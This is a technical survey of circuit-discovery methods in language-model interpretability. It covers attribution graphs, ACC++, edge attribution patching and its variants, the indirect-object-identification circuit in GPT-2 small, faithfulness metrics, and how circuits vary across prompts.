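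Even a perfectly accurate graph would leave out the conditions under which its edges exist. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows information passing from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not why attention heads attended to that token. They probably did so because it also followed "Aunt". The frozen attention pattern contains the result of that match but not the rule behind it, so the graph gives no basis for predicting what the model would do if the earlier name had followed "Uncle".

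The features themselves may be specific to a context. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. If a feature were labelled "say 'during'" on the basis of one graph, the label would be much broader than the feature's behaviour.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. The researchers had to compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" to find this, because the suppressed features would not normally appear in a graph for Michael Jordan alone.

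### Connections that do not depend on the prompt

To get beyond single prompts, Ameisen and colleagues also studied the fixed connections between features, which they call global weights. Part of each edge comes from such a connection:

edge from s to t = a_s × V_st + the part carried by attention heads

V_st, the "virtual weight", is the inner product of two learned vectors. One is the sum of what feature s writes to the stream in the layers before t, and the other is the direction in the stream that t responds to. V_st is the same for every prompt.

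Virtual weights are hard to interpret because of interference. Millions of features share one residual stream, so their directions overlap and nearly every pair has some virtual weight, including pairs that are never active together. A large weight between a feature for board games and one for tax law would have no effect if no text ever activated both. Ameisen and colleagues examined the connections of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, many joined features that were never active at the same time.

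Their correction multiplies each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together:

corrected weight = V_st × mean(a_s × a_t) / mean(a_t)

If two features, s and t, have a virtual weight of 5 but are never active together, the corrected weight is 0. If the virtual weight is 0.5 and the average activation of s, weighted by t's activation, is 4, the corrected weight is 2. For a feature that promotes the names of games, the corrected ranking removed many unrelated connections and kept the sensible ones.

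The corrected weights are no longer independent of the input, because the correction uses averages from a sample of texts. Ameisen and colleagues report that some extremely small virtual weights receive large corrected values, which means that these values come mostly from the activation statistics. The correction also misses inhibition. If s always prevents t from activating, the product a_s × a_t is always zero, so the corrected weight is zero however important the connection is. The correction also leaves out the part of the edge carried by attention.

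Restricting the features to a narrow task worked better. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's graph has one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. One feature on the last-digit path detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. The researchers then ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most virtual weights between these features made sense. For example, the features for "7 + 8" and "6 + 9" both fed the features for sums ending in 5.

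This result is type-level because it covers every sum in a stated range, but it is about the weights of the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues say that the units and connections of an ideal circuit would be valid for all inputs, and that their own graphs are valid only locally.

### Tracing attention in the original model

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method that traces why attention heads attend where they do, which attribution graphs leave out. ACC++ uses a single run of the original model, with no transcoder or corrupted prompt.

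Before the model converts attention scores into shares, a head's score for attending from position d to position s is

score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

where x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two positions, and Ω combines the head's query and key matrices. A standard operation, singular value decomposition, splits Ω into separate directions:

Ω = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The stream x_d is itself a sum of the outputs o₁, o₂, … of earlier components, so the score splits into one term, (o_i · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_s), for each pair of a component i and a direction k. Each pair is a candidate "signal" from that component to the head.

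ACC++ then works as follows:

1. It selects a head and a pair of positions between which the head attends strongly.
2. It splits the stream at position d into the outputs of earlier components.
3. It forms the candidate signals by projecting each output onto each direction of Ω.
4. It ranks the signals by their estimated contribution to the head's attention and removes them from the top of the list, recalculating the attention each time, until the attention falls below a threshold.

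ACC++ does the same for the stream at position s. Suppose a head gives "Mary" 70% of its attention and the threshold is 20%. If removing three signals one at a time lowers that share to 55%, 35% and then 12%, those three signals become edges of the circuit. ACC++ starts with the components that directly affect the logits and repeats the procedure on the heads it finds further back.

Because the method removes signals cumulatively, it can detect overdetermination, where either of two signals is enough to hold the head's attention. But the removal order is only an estimate, so the set may contain unnecessary signals, and would then fail Halpern's requirement that a cause be minimal.

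On IOI prompts, the circuits in GPT-2 small had 85 nodes and 154 edges on average, compared with 205 nodes and 639 edges for an earlier version of the method. In an automated test, one language model described the signals and another judged the descriptions. The test rated 63% of the signals as interpretable in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google.

The removal test shows which signals a head's attention depended on, but not whether those signals caused the output. Franco and colleagues did ablate some of the signals on IOI, and often found an effect on performance. The method also does not trace what drives the MLP blocks. On the Dallas prompt, which Franco and colleagues traced in Gemma-2 2B, it could show that an MLP block's output directed a later head's attention, but not which earlier components led the block to produce that output. Attribution graphs have the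 reverse limitation, because they trace the inputs to the features that replace the MLPs but take attention as given.

An ACC++ circuit is still specific to one prompt, and Franco and colleagues found that IOI circuits varied systematically with the form of the prompt.

### From one graph to many

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) addressed the arbitrary choice of pruning threshold by pruning each attribution graph in nine ways and keeping only the edges that survived every time. It used 70 prompts, mostly short factual questions, with 50 run on Gemma-2 2B and 20 on Meta's Llama-3.2 1B. Two prunings of the same Gemma graph shared on average a third of their combined edges, so a circuit from a single setting contains many edges that another reasonable setting would drop. The consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than the union of the nine pruned graphs, yet carried 81% of the full graph's total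 edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama.

Parekh also patched the consensus nodes from one prompt into another on 20 prompts. The logits moved towards the other prompt's answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 34.2 for all the nodes that survived any pruning. This is evidence that the consensus nodes matter, but each consensus comes from one prompt's graph, so an edge that survives all nine prunings may be absent on another prompt.

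Another approach is to look for motifs, which are structural patterns that recur across many graphs. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds an attribution graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and looks for "structural fingerprints" that distinguish sound steps from faulty ones. Such a pattern would be a type-level regularity, meaning one that holds across many runs, and could help catch errors. But according to the paper, the method does not observe the underlying circuits directly, so a fingerprint could be reliable without anyone knowing what mechanism produces it.

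Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, instead test what each feature does on other prompts before labelling it. For each graph, a language model writes a few related "probe" prompts, and fixed rules group the features by where they are active. One feature in Gemma-2 2B was most active on "is" in the Dallas prompt, which made it look like a detector for that word. On the probes it was also active on "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital". Birardi and Paulo therefore labelled it "say 'capital'", which the original prompt alone could not have justified.

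They tested the groups by swapping them between prompts, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California, but without freezing attention. Across 2,450 pairs of US states, the swaps changed the model's answer to the intended capital 72.8% of the time. When they tried to change the answer from each of the 49 other states to Texas, their groups succeeded for 40 states, groups labelled by people for 38, and random features for none. Choosing the most influential features in the graph, regardless of meaning, worked for at most 6.

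These results are good evidence that the graphs for different states contain parts with corresponding roles. But the criterion was generous. A swap counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, and the researchers searched for a suitable strength when the default failed (though the random features had the same advantages). The success rate also varied by subject, from 77.8% for book authors to 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters' first names. Each subject used a single sentence template, so the tests varied the names but not the wording.

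In a smaller comparison, Birardi and Paulo found that 25 of 39 features from the Dallas graph carried over to the Oakland prompt. These were mostly in early layers (layer 6.3 on average). The other 14 were in layer 16.4 on average, and most promoted particular words such as "Austin". In this one pair of prompts, the later part of the graph was much more specific to its prompt than the earlier part.

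## What does a circuit averaged over many prompts describe?

Most published circuits are task circuits, which combine measurements from hundreds or thousands of prompts. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit set the pattern for this work. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes it as the most studied language model circuit.

### The 26 heads

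Wang and colleagues wanted to know which heads act on which. Ordinary patching lets every later component respond to a changed head, so they used a narrower version, path patching, which changes only what one head sends to a chosen destination and holds the other heads at their original outputs. They looked first for heads that act directly on the logits, then for heads that act on those heads, and so on back through the layers.

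The search produced seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero, and "token" in a group's name means a text token.

| Group | Heads | Role on the prompt about Mary and John |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
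| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and pass on the same position |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry this information to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
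| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Do more of the copying when the name movers fail |

The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject of the main clause, here "John". To find out what these four heads pass on, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45 when the altered prompts had random names in the same places, and to −0.99 when they had the first "John" and "Mary" swapped. The position of the repeated name therefore matters more than which name it is.

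Some of the evidence for these roles comes from outside the task. Wang and colleagues multiplied the representations of many names by the matrices that determine what a name mover writes, and the name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. On sequences of random tokens, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the preceding token more than any other heads in the model. Results like these support the organisational reading better than an average effect on IOI prompts does, because they concern what a head does in general.

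Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict when the model would fail. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the right name as well should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John had no such effect (0.4%). They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

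The 26 heads are only part of the mechanism, because the researchers left all the MLP blocks in place. Removing every MLP block after the first stops the model from doing the task.

### What the reference prompts remove

For ablation, Wang and colleagues used averages over prompts with three unrelated names. Averaging removes information that varies across these prompts, such as which names appear, and keeps information that is the same in all of them. A name should come next at the end of every prompt, so the averages preserve that information and the circuit does not have to supply it.

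"Interpretability in the Wild" could not use averages over the IOI prompts themselves, because a name occurs twice in every one of them and the averages would have preserved this clue. It also took a separate average for each position in each template. The fifth word may be a name in one template and a verb in another, so averaging across templates would have destroyed grammatical information as well.

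### Three criteria

F(M) is the full model's average logit difference over the IOI prompts, and F(C) is the circuit's. Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria.

Faithfulness requires the circuit's performance, F(C), to be close to the model's, F(M). The gap |F(M) − F(C)| was 0.46 and F(M) was 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness requires the circuit to contain everything the model uses. Suppose a model has two separate circuits for a task and either is enough. A researcher who found only one would get a perfect faithfulness score. To expose the omission, one removes the same set of heads K from both the circuit and the model and compares what is left:

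incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If K is the whole circuit the researcher found, removing K leaves nothing of C, but the model still does the task using the other circuit, so the difference in performance is large.

Minimality requires every head v in the circuit to matter, at least after the removal of some other set K:

minimality score = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

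The set K is necessary because of the backup heads, which matter little while the name movers are intact.

Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the result by only about 1% of the model's logit difference. Completeness was harder to establish. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads produced small differences between the circuit and the model. But when they built up K one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

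Faithfulness alone would have favoured a simpler circuit of 13 of these heads, with no backup or negative heads, which left a gap of only 0.1. Wang and colleagues showed that this circuit was less complete than the full published one, because removing random sets or whole groups of heads reduced its performance much more than the model's. The published circuit itself did worst on completeness, which is closer than faithfulness to a claim about causal organisation because it depends on what happens under further interventions.

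### Scoring edges automatically

Wang and colleagues did much of this work by hand. Later methods automate the search and usually look for edges instead of heads. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when a head's query, key and value count as separate inputs.

ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) works through the graph from the output towards the input. According to *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), it removes an edge if the task metric then stays within a chosen tolerance of its full-model value, and the remaining edges form the circuit. It runs the model separately for each edge it tests.

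Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. If zᵤ is the output of component u on the clean prompt and z′ᵤ its output on the corrupted one, the score of the edge from u to a later component v is

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where L is the task metric with its sign reversed and ∇ᵥL is the gradient, the rate at which L changes as the input to v changes. The score is an estimate of how much the metric would fall if the edge carried its corrupted value.

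The gradient describes only very small changes, but patching often makes a large one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) addresses this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for "integrated gradients". EAP-IG averages the gradient over several blends of the corrupted and clean inputs. Suppose the metric rises with an activation until the activation reaches 1 and then stays flat. The activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so patching would lower the metric by 1. The gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0. With five steps, EAP-IG takes the gradient at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The gradient is 1 at the first step and zero at the others, so the average is 0.2. The score is therefore 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is still less than the actual drop of 1 but no longer zero.

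To find a circuit for a task, researchers average each edge's score over all the prompts and keep the edges with the largest absolute averages. Using absolute values lets the circuit include edges that work against the right answer. Effects that cancel across prompts are still lost, because the scores are averaged before the absolute value is taken. Hanna and colleagues got more faithful circuits by choosing edges with a step-by-step search than by simply taking the highest-ranked ones. They then deleted any component left without an input or an output.

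In tests on GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits on all six tasks. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. But on IOI, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits found by actually patching each edge quickly passed 0.8.

The average score is also an estimate from a sample, so another sample from the same templates can produce a different circuit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduce this instability with a method called CEAP. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation, whereas CEAP multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in that step. When they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same set, the four CEAP circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as the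 EAP-IG circuits did.

### The faithfulness ratio

Different tasks have different metrics, so Hanna and colleagues put faithfulness on a common scale:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here b is the full model's score on the clean prompts, b′ is its score on the corrupted prompts, and m is the circuit's score on the clean prompts when every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted prompts. The ratio is the circuit's change in the metric between corrupted and clean input divided by the full model's change. It is 1 for the full model and 0 for an empty circuit.

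Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompts and −3.5 on corrupted prompts that swap the names, and the circuit's logit difference on the clean prompts is 2.8. The circuit's faithfulness is then (2.8 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.9. Wang and colleagues instead divide the circuit's logit difference by the model's, which gives 2.8 / 3.5 = 80% for the same outputs.

The size of a circuit depends on how much faithfulness the researcher requires. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* uses a target of 85%. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) applied EAP-IG to a standard model and to one adversarially trained to be more robust to inputs designed to mislead it. On IOI, the two models needed equally large circuits for 85% faithfulness, but the robust model needed substantially fewer edges for 90% or 95%. On a year-comparison task,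 the robust model needed 2,000 edges for 95% faithfulness, while the standard model needed 8,000. A claim that one model has a "simpler circuit" than another should therefore specify the faithfulness threshold.

### An average that describes no run

Suppose that three heads contribute to the logit difference on 100 prompts, and that their contributions simply add up.

| Head | Prompts 1–50 | Prompts 51–100 | Average |
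|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A method that keeps the two heads with the highest average contributions returns the circuit {A, B} and drops C, the only head that contributes on every prompt. A and B never contribute on the same prompt, so a diagram that includes both does not describe any run of the model.

The faithfulness score would not reveal the problem, even if computed separately for each prompt. The full model's logit difference is 2.9 on every prompt. If the corrupted value is zero, {A, B} gives 2.0 on every prompt, so its faithfulness is always 69%. Adding C raises the score to 100%, but the model still does not use the three heads together.

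*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* counts how often a head matters, which gives a different answer. A rule that kept heads present in at least 60% of the prompt-level circuits would return only C, which all the runs share but which accounts for less than a third of the behaviour. A better description is that C is always involved, with A on some prompts and B on others, but no single list of heads can express this. The example is plausible, since Wu and colleagues report that prompts written to different templates activate different circuits.

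### The score depends on the test

Miller and colleagues tested the published IOI circuit in several ways. Ablating individual edges instead of whole heads raised the scores substantially. Replacing activations with values from one three-name prompt, instead of an average over many, lowered them, although for edges the difference was not statistically significant. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, with separate edges and positions, had a median score well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

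A circuit's score depends even on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, then took the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.6 and 1.0. The averages are 2.25 and 2.3, so the score is 102%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 90% and 200%, which average to 145%. The second method also gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit.

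Miller and colleagues argue that these choices change the question being asked as well as the answer. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its correct circuit was known. The program computes, at each character in a string, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge in the network carries only the position of each character. Setting that edge to zero removes the position and makes the output wrong, so by this test the edge belongs to the circuit. Replacing its value with the one from another string changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every string, so by this test the edge does not belong. Both results are valid, because the choice of ablation determines whether keeping track of positions counts as part of the task.

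The same applies to IOI. Miller and colleagues recommend ablating with zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and with averages if it should include only the choice between names. A claim about a circuit averaged over many prompts is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the ablation and the metric as well as the prompts.

### Positions in the prompt

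Wang and colleagues' circuit consists of heads at particular positions, and includes 1.1% of all head-position pairs. An induction head belongs to it only at the second "John". In its original form, ACDC ablates an edge at all positions at once, so its circuits don't show where in the sentence a connection matters. An edge's effects at different positions can also cancel out, as can its effects on different prompts.

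*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) aims to keep information about token positions in an automated search, which can be done by giving each position its own edges. But averaging over prompts this way requires their positions to correspond. Wang and colleagues ensured this by using only names, places and objects that are one token long and by averaging within each template. In ordinary text, the second mention of a name can come anywhere, so a circuit that covers many kinds of sentence would have to define positions by their role, such as "the repeated name".

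Marking positions also makes a claim easier to refute. Miller and colleagues tested a published circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions, and its score dropped when they restricted it to the positions its discoverers had specified. They concluded that the circuit also contributes significantly at other positions.

### Failures behind a good average

A circuit can match the model on average while overshooting on some prompts and falling short on others. For IOI, Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers scored tens of thousands of percent. They recommend evaluating circuits on the worst case as well as the average.

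uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the worst cases directly. They measured the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's and the circuit's predictions for the next text token, which is 0 when the two agree completely. If the model were certain of one word, a divergence of 5 would mean that the circuit gave that word a probability of about 0.7%. They paired 1,000 clean IOI prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones in every combination. The mean divergence was 5.15 and the largest was 14.64.

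The worst case was an ordinary sentence in which Tiffany and Sean go to the house and Sean gives a basketball to someone. The model's most likely next word was "Tiffany", by a wide margin, and the circuit's was "them". Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, although these were only two of the eight objects in the prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The other four pairs involved a basketball, so romantic contexts can't be the whole explanation.

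The test was stricter than usual because the corrupted prompt could also mention a different place and object. With the place and object matched, the mean divergence fell to 0.59. The circuit is therefore much better on average than the first figure suggests, but its worst case still had a divergence of nearly 9, more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. A published circuit for choosing a later year did much better, and even in its ten worst cases its first choice was always the same as the model's.

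### Small denominators

Wu and colleagues argue that most extreme faithfulness scores on single prompts are artifacts of the metric. Faithfulness is a ratio that divides by the change in the full model's output between corrupted and clean input, and on some prompts this change is close to zero. On one subject-verb agreement prompt, unfaithfulness (the distance of the ratio from 1) was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 edges and rose to about 80 when they made the circuit larger.

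Averaging over prompts cannot be the main reason for such scores, because they persisted even with a separate circuit for each prompt. The highest scores usually occurred on prompts where the full model's change was small. When the gap between circuit and model was not divided by that change, it tended instead to be larger on prompts where the change was large.

This leaves the question of why circuits do relatively worse on prompts with a small change. Wu and colleagues' explanation is a pattern they call selective contribution scaling. When one prompt produces a stronger response than another, the most important edges contribute much more to it, while the minor edges contribute about the same as before. The edges left out of a circuit therefore account for a larger share of a weak response. With invented numbers:

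| | Edges in the circuit | Edges left out | Full model | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong response | +4.0 | −0.4 | 3.6 | 111% |
| Weak response | +0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 500% |

The circuit misses the model's output by 0.4 on both prompts, yet one faithfulness score looks good and the other absurd. Wu and colleagues found the correlations they expected in two small models on three tasks, including IOI. They conclude that faithfulness is a poor measure for comparing prompts but still useful for tracking how a circuit improves as it grows.

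A denominator near zero accounts well for scores in the tens of thousands of percent, but not for the failures that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found. They used KL divergence, which has no such denominator, and the full model's preference was strong on the sentence about Tiffany and Sean.

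## Do all prompts for one task use the same circuit?

A task circuit describes single runs well only if the model handles all the prompts for the task in much the same way. The model in the invented three-head example doesn't, because it uses head A for half the prompts and head B for the other half. In 2026 several groups of researchers traced circuits prompt by prompt and found that real models also handle prompts for the same task differently, to varying degrees.

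### Resampling and rephrasing

Two circuits for one task can differ because of the sample of prompts or because of the model. Wu and colleagues call the first resampling variance, where researchers draw new prompts from the same templates and get a different circuit, which can happen by chance. The second is rephrasing variance, where the circuit changes with the wording of the prompts, possibly because the model uses different mechanisms for different wordings.

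Resampling variance comes partly from the scoring method, and Wu and colleagues designed CEAP to reduce it. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an edge's activation, while CEAP multiplies the gradient by the change at each step.

The difference matters when an activation changes unevenly. Suppose again that a metric stops rising once an edge's activation reaches 1, and that the activation climbs to 1 in the first fifth of the steps and ends at 3. Patching this edge would lower the metric by 1. The gradient is 1 for the first fifth of the steps and 0 afterwards, so EAP-IG scores the edge at 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. CEAP scores it at (1 × 1) + (0 × 2) = 1, the correct value. A second edge's activation rises evenly from 0 to 0.8 with a gradient of 1 throughout, and both methods score it at 0.8. EAP-IG therefore ranks the second edge above the first, although patching the first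 lowers the metric more.

Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP ranks edges correctly whenever the metric is a sum of separate contributions from each edge, and that EAP-IG may not. A language model's output is generally not such a sum, so the proof supports CEAP but does not guarantee its rankings. If the model uses different parts for different wordings, no scoring method can remove the variance caused by rephrasing.

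### Circuits that follow the template

To test this, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts per task and searched for a circuit on each prompt separately, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They compared the circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no edges.

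For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially but shared almost no edges with circuits from the other group. The circuits were large enough to reproduce the model's behaviour fairly well, with an average unfaithfulness below 0.2.

The task includes sentences that begin "The guest from the hotels", where the verb must agree with the first noun, and sentences that begin "The books that the guest", where it must agree with the second. Both are subject-verb agreement, but finding the subject arguably takes different steps in each, so a dataset for one named task can contain more than one problem. This explanation is harder to apply to indirect object identification, because one short procedure solves every prompt.

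Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) traced IOI circuits one prompt at a time in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, the first version of the paper that introduced ACC++. They wrote 15 templates and generated 100 prompts for each template in both name orders, 3,000 in all. They then traced every prompt that the model answered correctly and grouped the circuits by similarity. For this comparison, they treated a circuit as a set of edges, each labelled with the signal it carried.

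The three models they tested gave three different patterns:

- In GPT-2 small the circuits formed two clearly separate families, one for each name order.
- In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they grouped mainly by wording, with little sign of a split by name order.
- In Gemma-2 2B there was a weak tendency to split by name order, but several clusters cut across both name order and wording. Circuits for the same template were hardly more alike than circuits in general.

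To see what distinguished the families, Franco and colleagues chose from each the circuit most similar on average to the rest of its family, then compared the signals that reached each head in these representative circuits. In GPT-2 small, head 5.9 received almost the same signals in both families. Heads 3.2 and 4.7 seemed to substitute for each other, since the signals one received in the first family closely matched those the other received in the second. Head 9.9, one of the main name movers, belonged to both circuits but received very different signals in each, and their cosine similarity was negative.

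A language model's descriptions of the signals suggest a reason. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct name comes second. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6 writes the same feature at the final "to". Head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the features at the two positions match. When the correct name comes first, as in the sentence about Mary and John, head 9.9 relies instead on more general features of sentence structure. A researcher who studied only prompts like that one would miss head 9.9's use of the second-item feature.

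The descriptions are less certain than the clusters because an automated procedure generated them and this comparison uses one representative circuit per family. But the difference in signals doesn't depend on the descriptions.

In Pythia-160M, the circuits for different prompts may differ less than they seem to. Franco and colleagues compared a template about people "working at" a place with one about people "commuting to" it. Most heads matched one to one and carried similar signals, but for different words in the prompt. This comparison doesn't settle whether such a difference in structure amounts to a different computation.

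Franco and colleagues state in the first version of the paper that there is no single circuit for IOI in any of the three models. In the abstract of the later version, for the 2026 ICML conference, they emphasise instead that prompt-specific circuits "form well-defined clusters". The two statements are compatible. The clusters show that the circuits for different prompts are not all unrelated. If they were, circuits would be almost useless for prediction. The later version also extends the work to IOI in four languages. The model reused components across languages, but the signals were often specific to one language, and more closely related languages tended to have more similar circuits.

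### Prompts on which the algorithm should fail

An earlier study seemed to show that the IOI circuit hardly changes. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested Wang and colleagues' circuit on prompts that its supposed algorithm cannot solve, because the algorithm discards the name that occurs twice. "DoubleIO" prompts add a sentence such as "Mary was happy", so that the right name also occurs twice, and "TripleIO" prompts add two sentences, so that it occurs three times. They measured the average logit difference on 200 generated prompts of each kind.

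| Prompts | Full model | Published circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit solved the prompts and outperformed the full model on both variants. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how the circuit was tested. In the published circuit, the only paths into the duplicate token heads come from the second "John", because no other name occurs twice in ordinary IOI prompts. The test ablates all paths outside the circuit, including those from the second "Mary". This removes the signal that "Mary" is also repeated, which makes the prompt easy again. The researchers call this effect "S2 hacking", where S2 is the second mention of the subject, "John". Head 8.6 attends about equally to the repeated "Mary" and the repeated "John" in the full model, but much more to "John" in the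 isolated circuit, which helps the name movers avoid the wrong answer.

Nainani and colleagues then used Wang and colleagues' method to search for new circuits for the two variants, and found the same 26 heads. The original circuit had 110 edges. The DoubleIO circuit kept all of them and added 10 from the second mention of "Mary" (92% edge overlap with the original), and the TripleIO circuit added 20 (85% overlap). But the new circuits reached only 77% and 78% of the full model's logit difference, so the reused heads don't account for everything the model does on these prompts.

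This result is compatible with Franco and colleagues' clusters because the two groups compared different things. Nainani and colleagues compared heads and the paths between them, whereas Franco and colleagues also compared the signals on those paths. Head 9.9 can be a name mover on every prompt and still find the name in different ways on different prompts. Franco and colleagues found weaker clusters when they compared only the components or edges. The earlier study, by Nainani and colleagues, also shows traces of the name-order split. On DoubleIO prompts, both the model and the new circuit did better when the right name came first, and head 2.2 attended mostly to whichever name came first.

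### Consistency and specificity

Comparing parts of different sizes shows even more clearly that the answer depends on what one counts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* Li and Subramani extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on six tasks, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about colours, and easy and hard science questions. In one version of the experiment, the parts were components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks), of which each model has between 234 and 1,188. In the other, they were single MLP neurons, of which each model has at least 229,000.

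A prompt's circuit Cᵢ consists of the highest-scoring 10% of parts on that prompt. The task circuit S_P contains every part that appears in at least a proportion P of the prompts' circuits. The measure of consistency is

Reuse@P = average over all prompts of (number of parts in both S_P and Cᵢ) / (number of parts in Cᵢ)

If each circuit were a random tenth of the model, almost no part would appear in half of them, and Reuse@50% would be close to zero. With EAP-IG scores, the median Reuse@50% across models and tasks was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons. By this measure, prompts for one task use nearly the same components but almost entirely different neurons.

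The figure for components falls as P rises. The mean was 60.8% when a component had to appear in 85% of circuits and 38.5% when it had to appear in all of them. A threshold of 50% can hide the kind of split that Franco and colleagues found. In the example with three heads, A and C form the circuit on half the prompts, and B and C on the other half. All three heads appear in at least half the circuits, so Reuse@50% is 100%. At P = 60% only C qualifies, so the score drops to 50% even though the model is the same.

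High reuse also says little about a task if the same parts turn up for every task. Li and Subramani call the missing property specificity and measure it by ablation:

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating the other five tasks' circuits

For components the gap was 0.7 percentage points, so ablating another task's circuit did about as much harm as ablating the right one. For neurons it was 29.4 points. Component circuits were thus consistent but not specific, and neuron circuits were specific but not consistent. (Here too the running example is awkward: ablating the neuron circuit for IOI did not reduce accuracy on IOI.)

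The lack of specificity weakens the most natural reading of the 88.6%, that the model has a mechanism for addition. Addition prompts may instead share components because the model needs them to process any text. In Llama-3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks. These were 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, a common behaviour that isn't specific to any task. Li and Subramani found one clear exception to this lack of specificity. At P = 100%, removing the components found only in the addition circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

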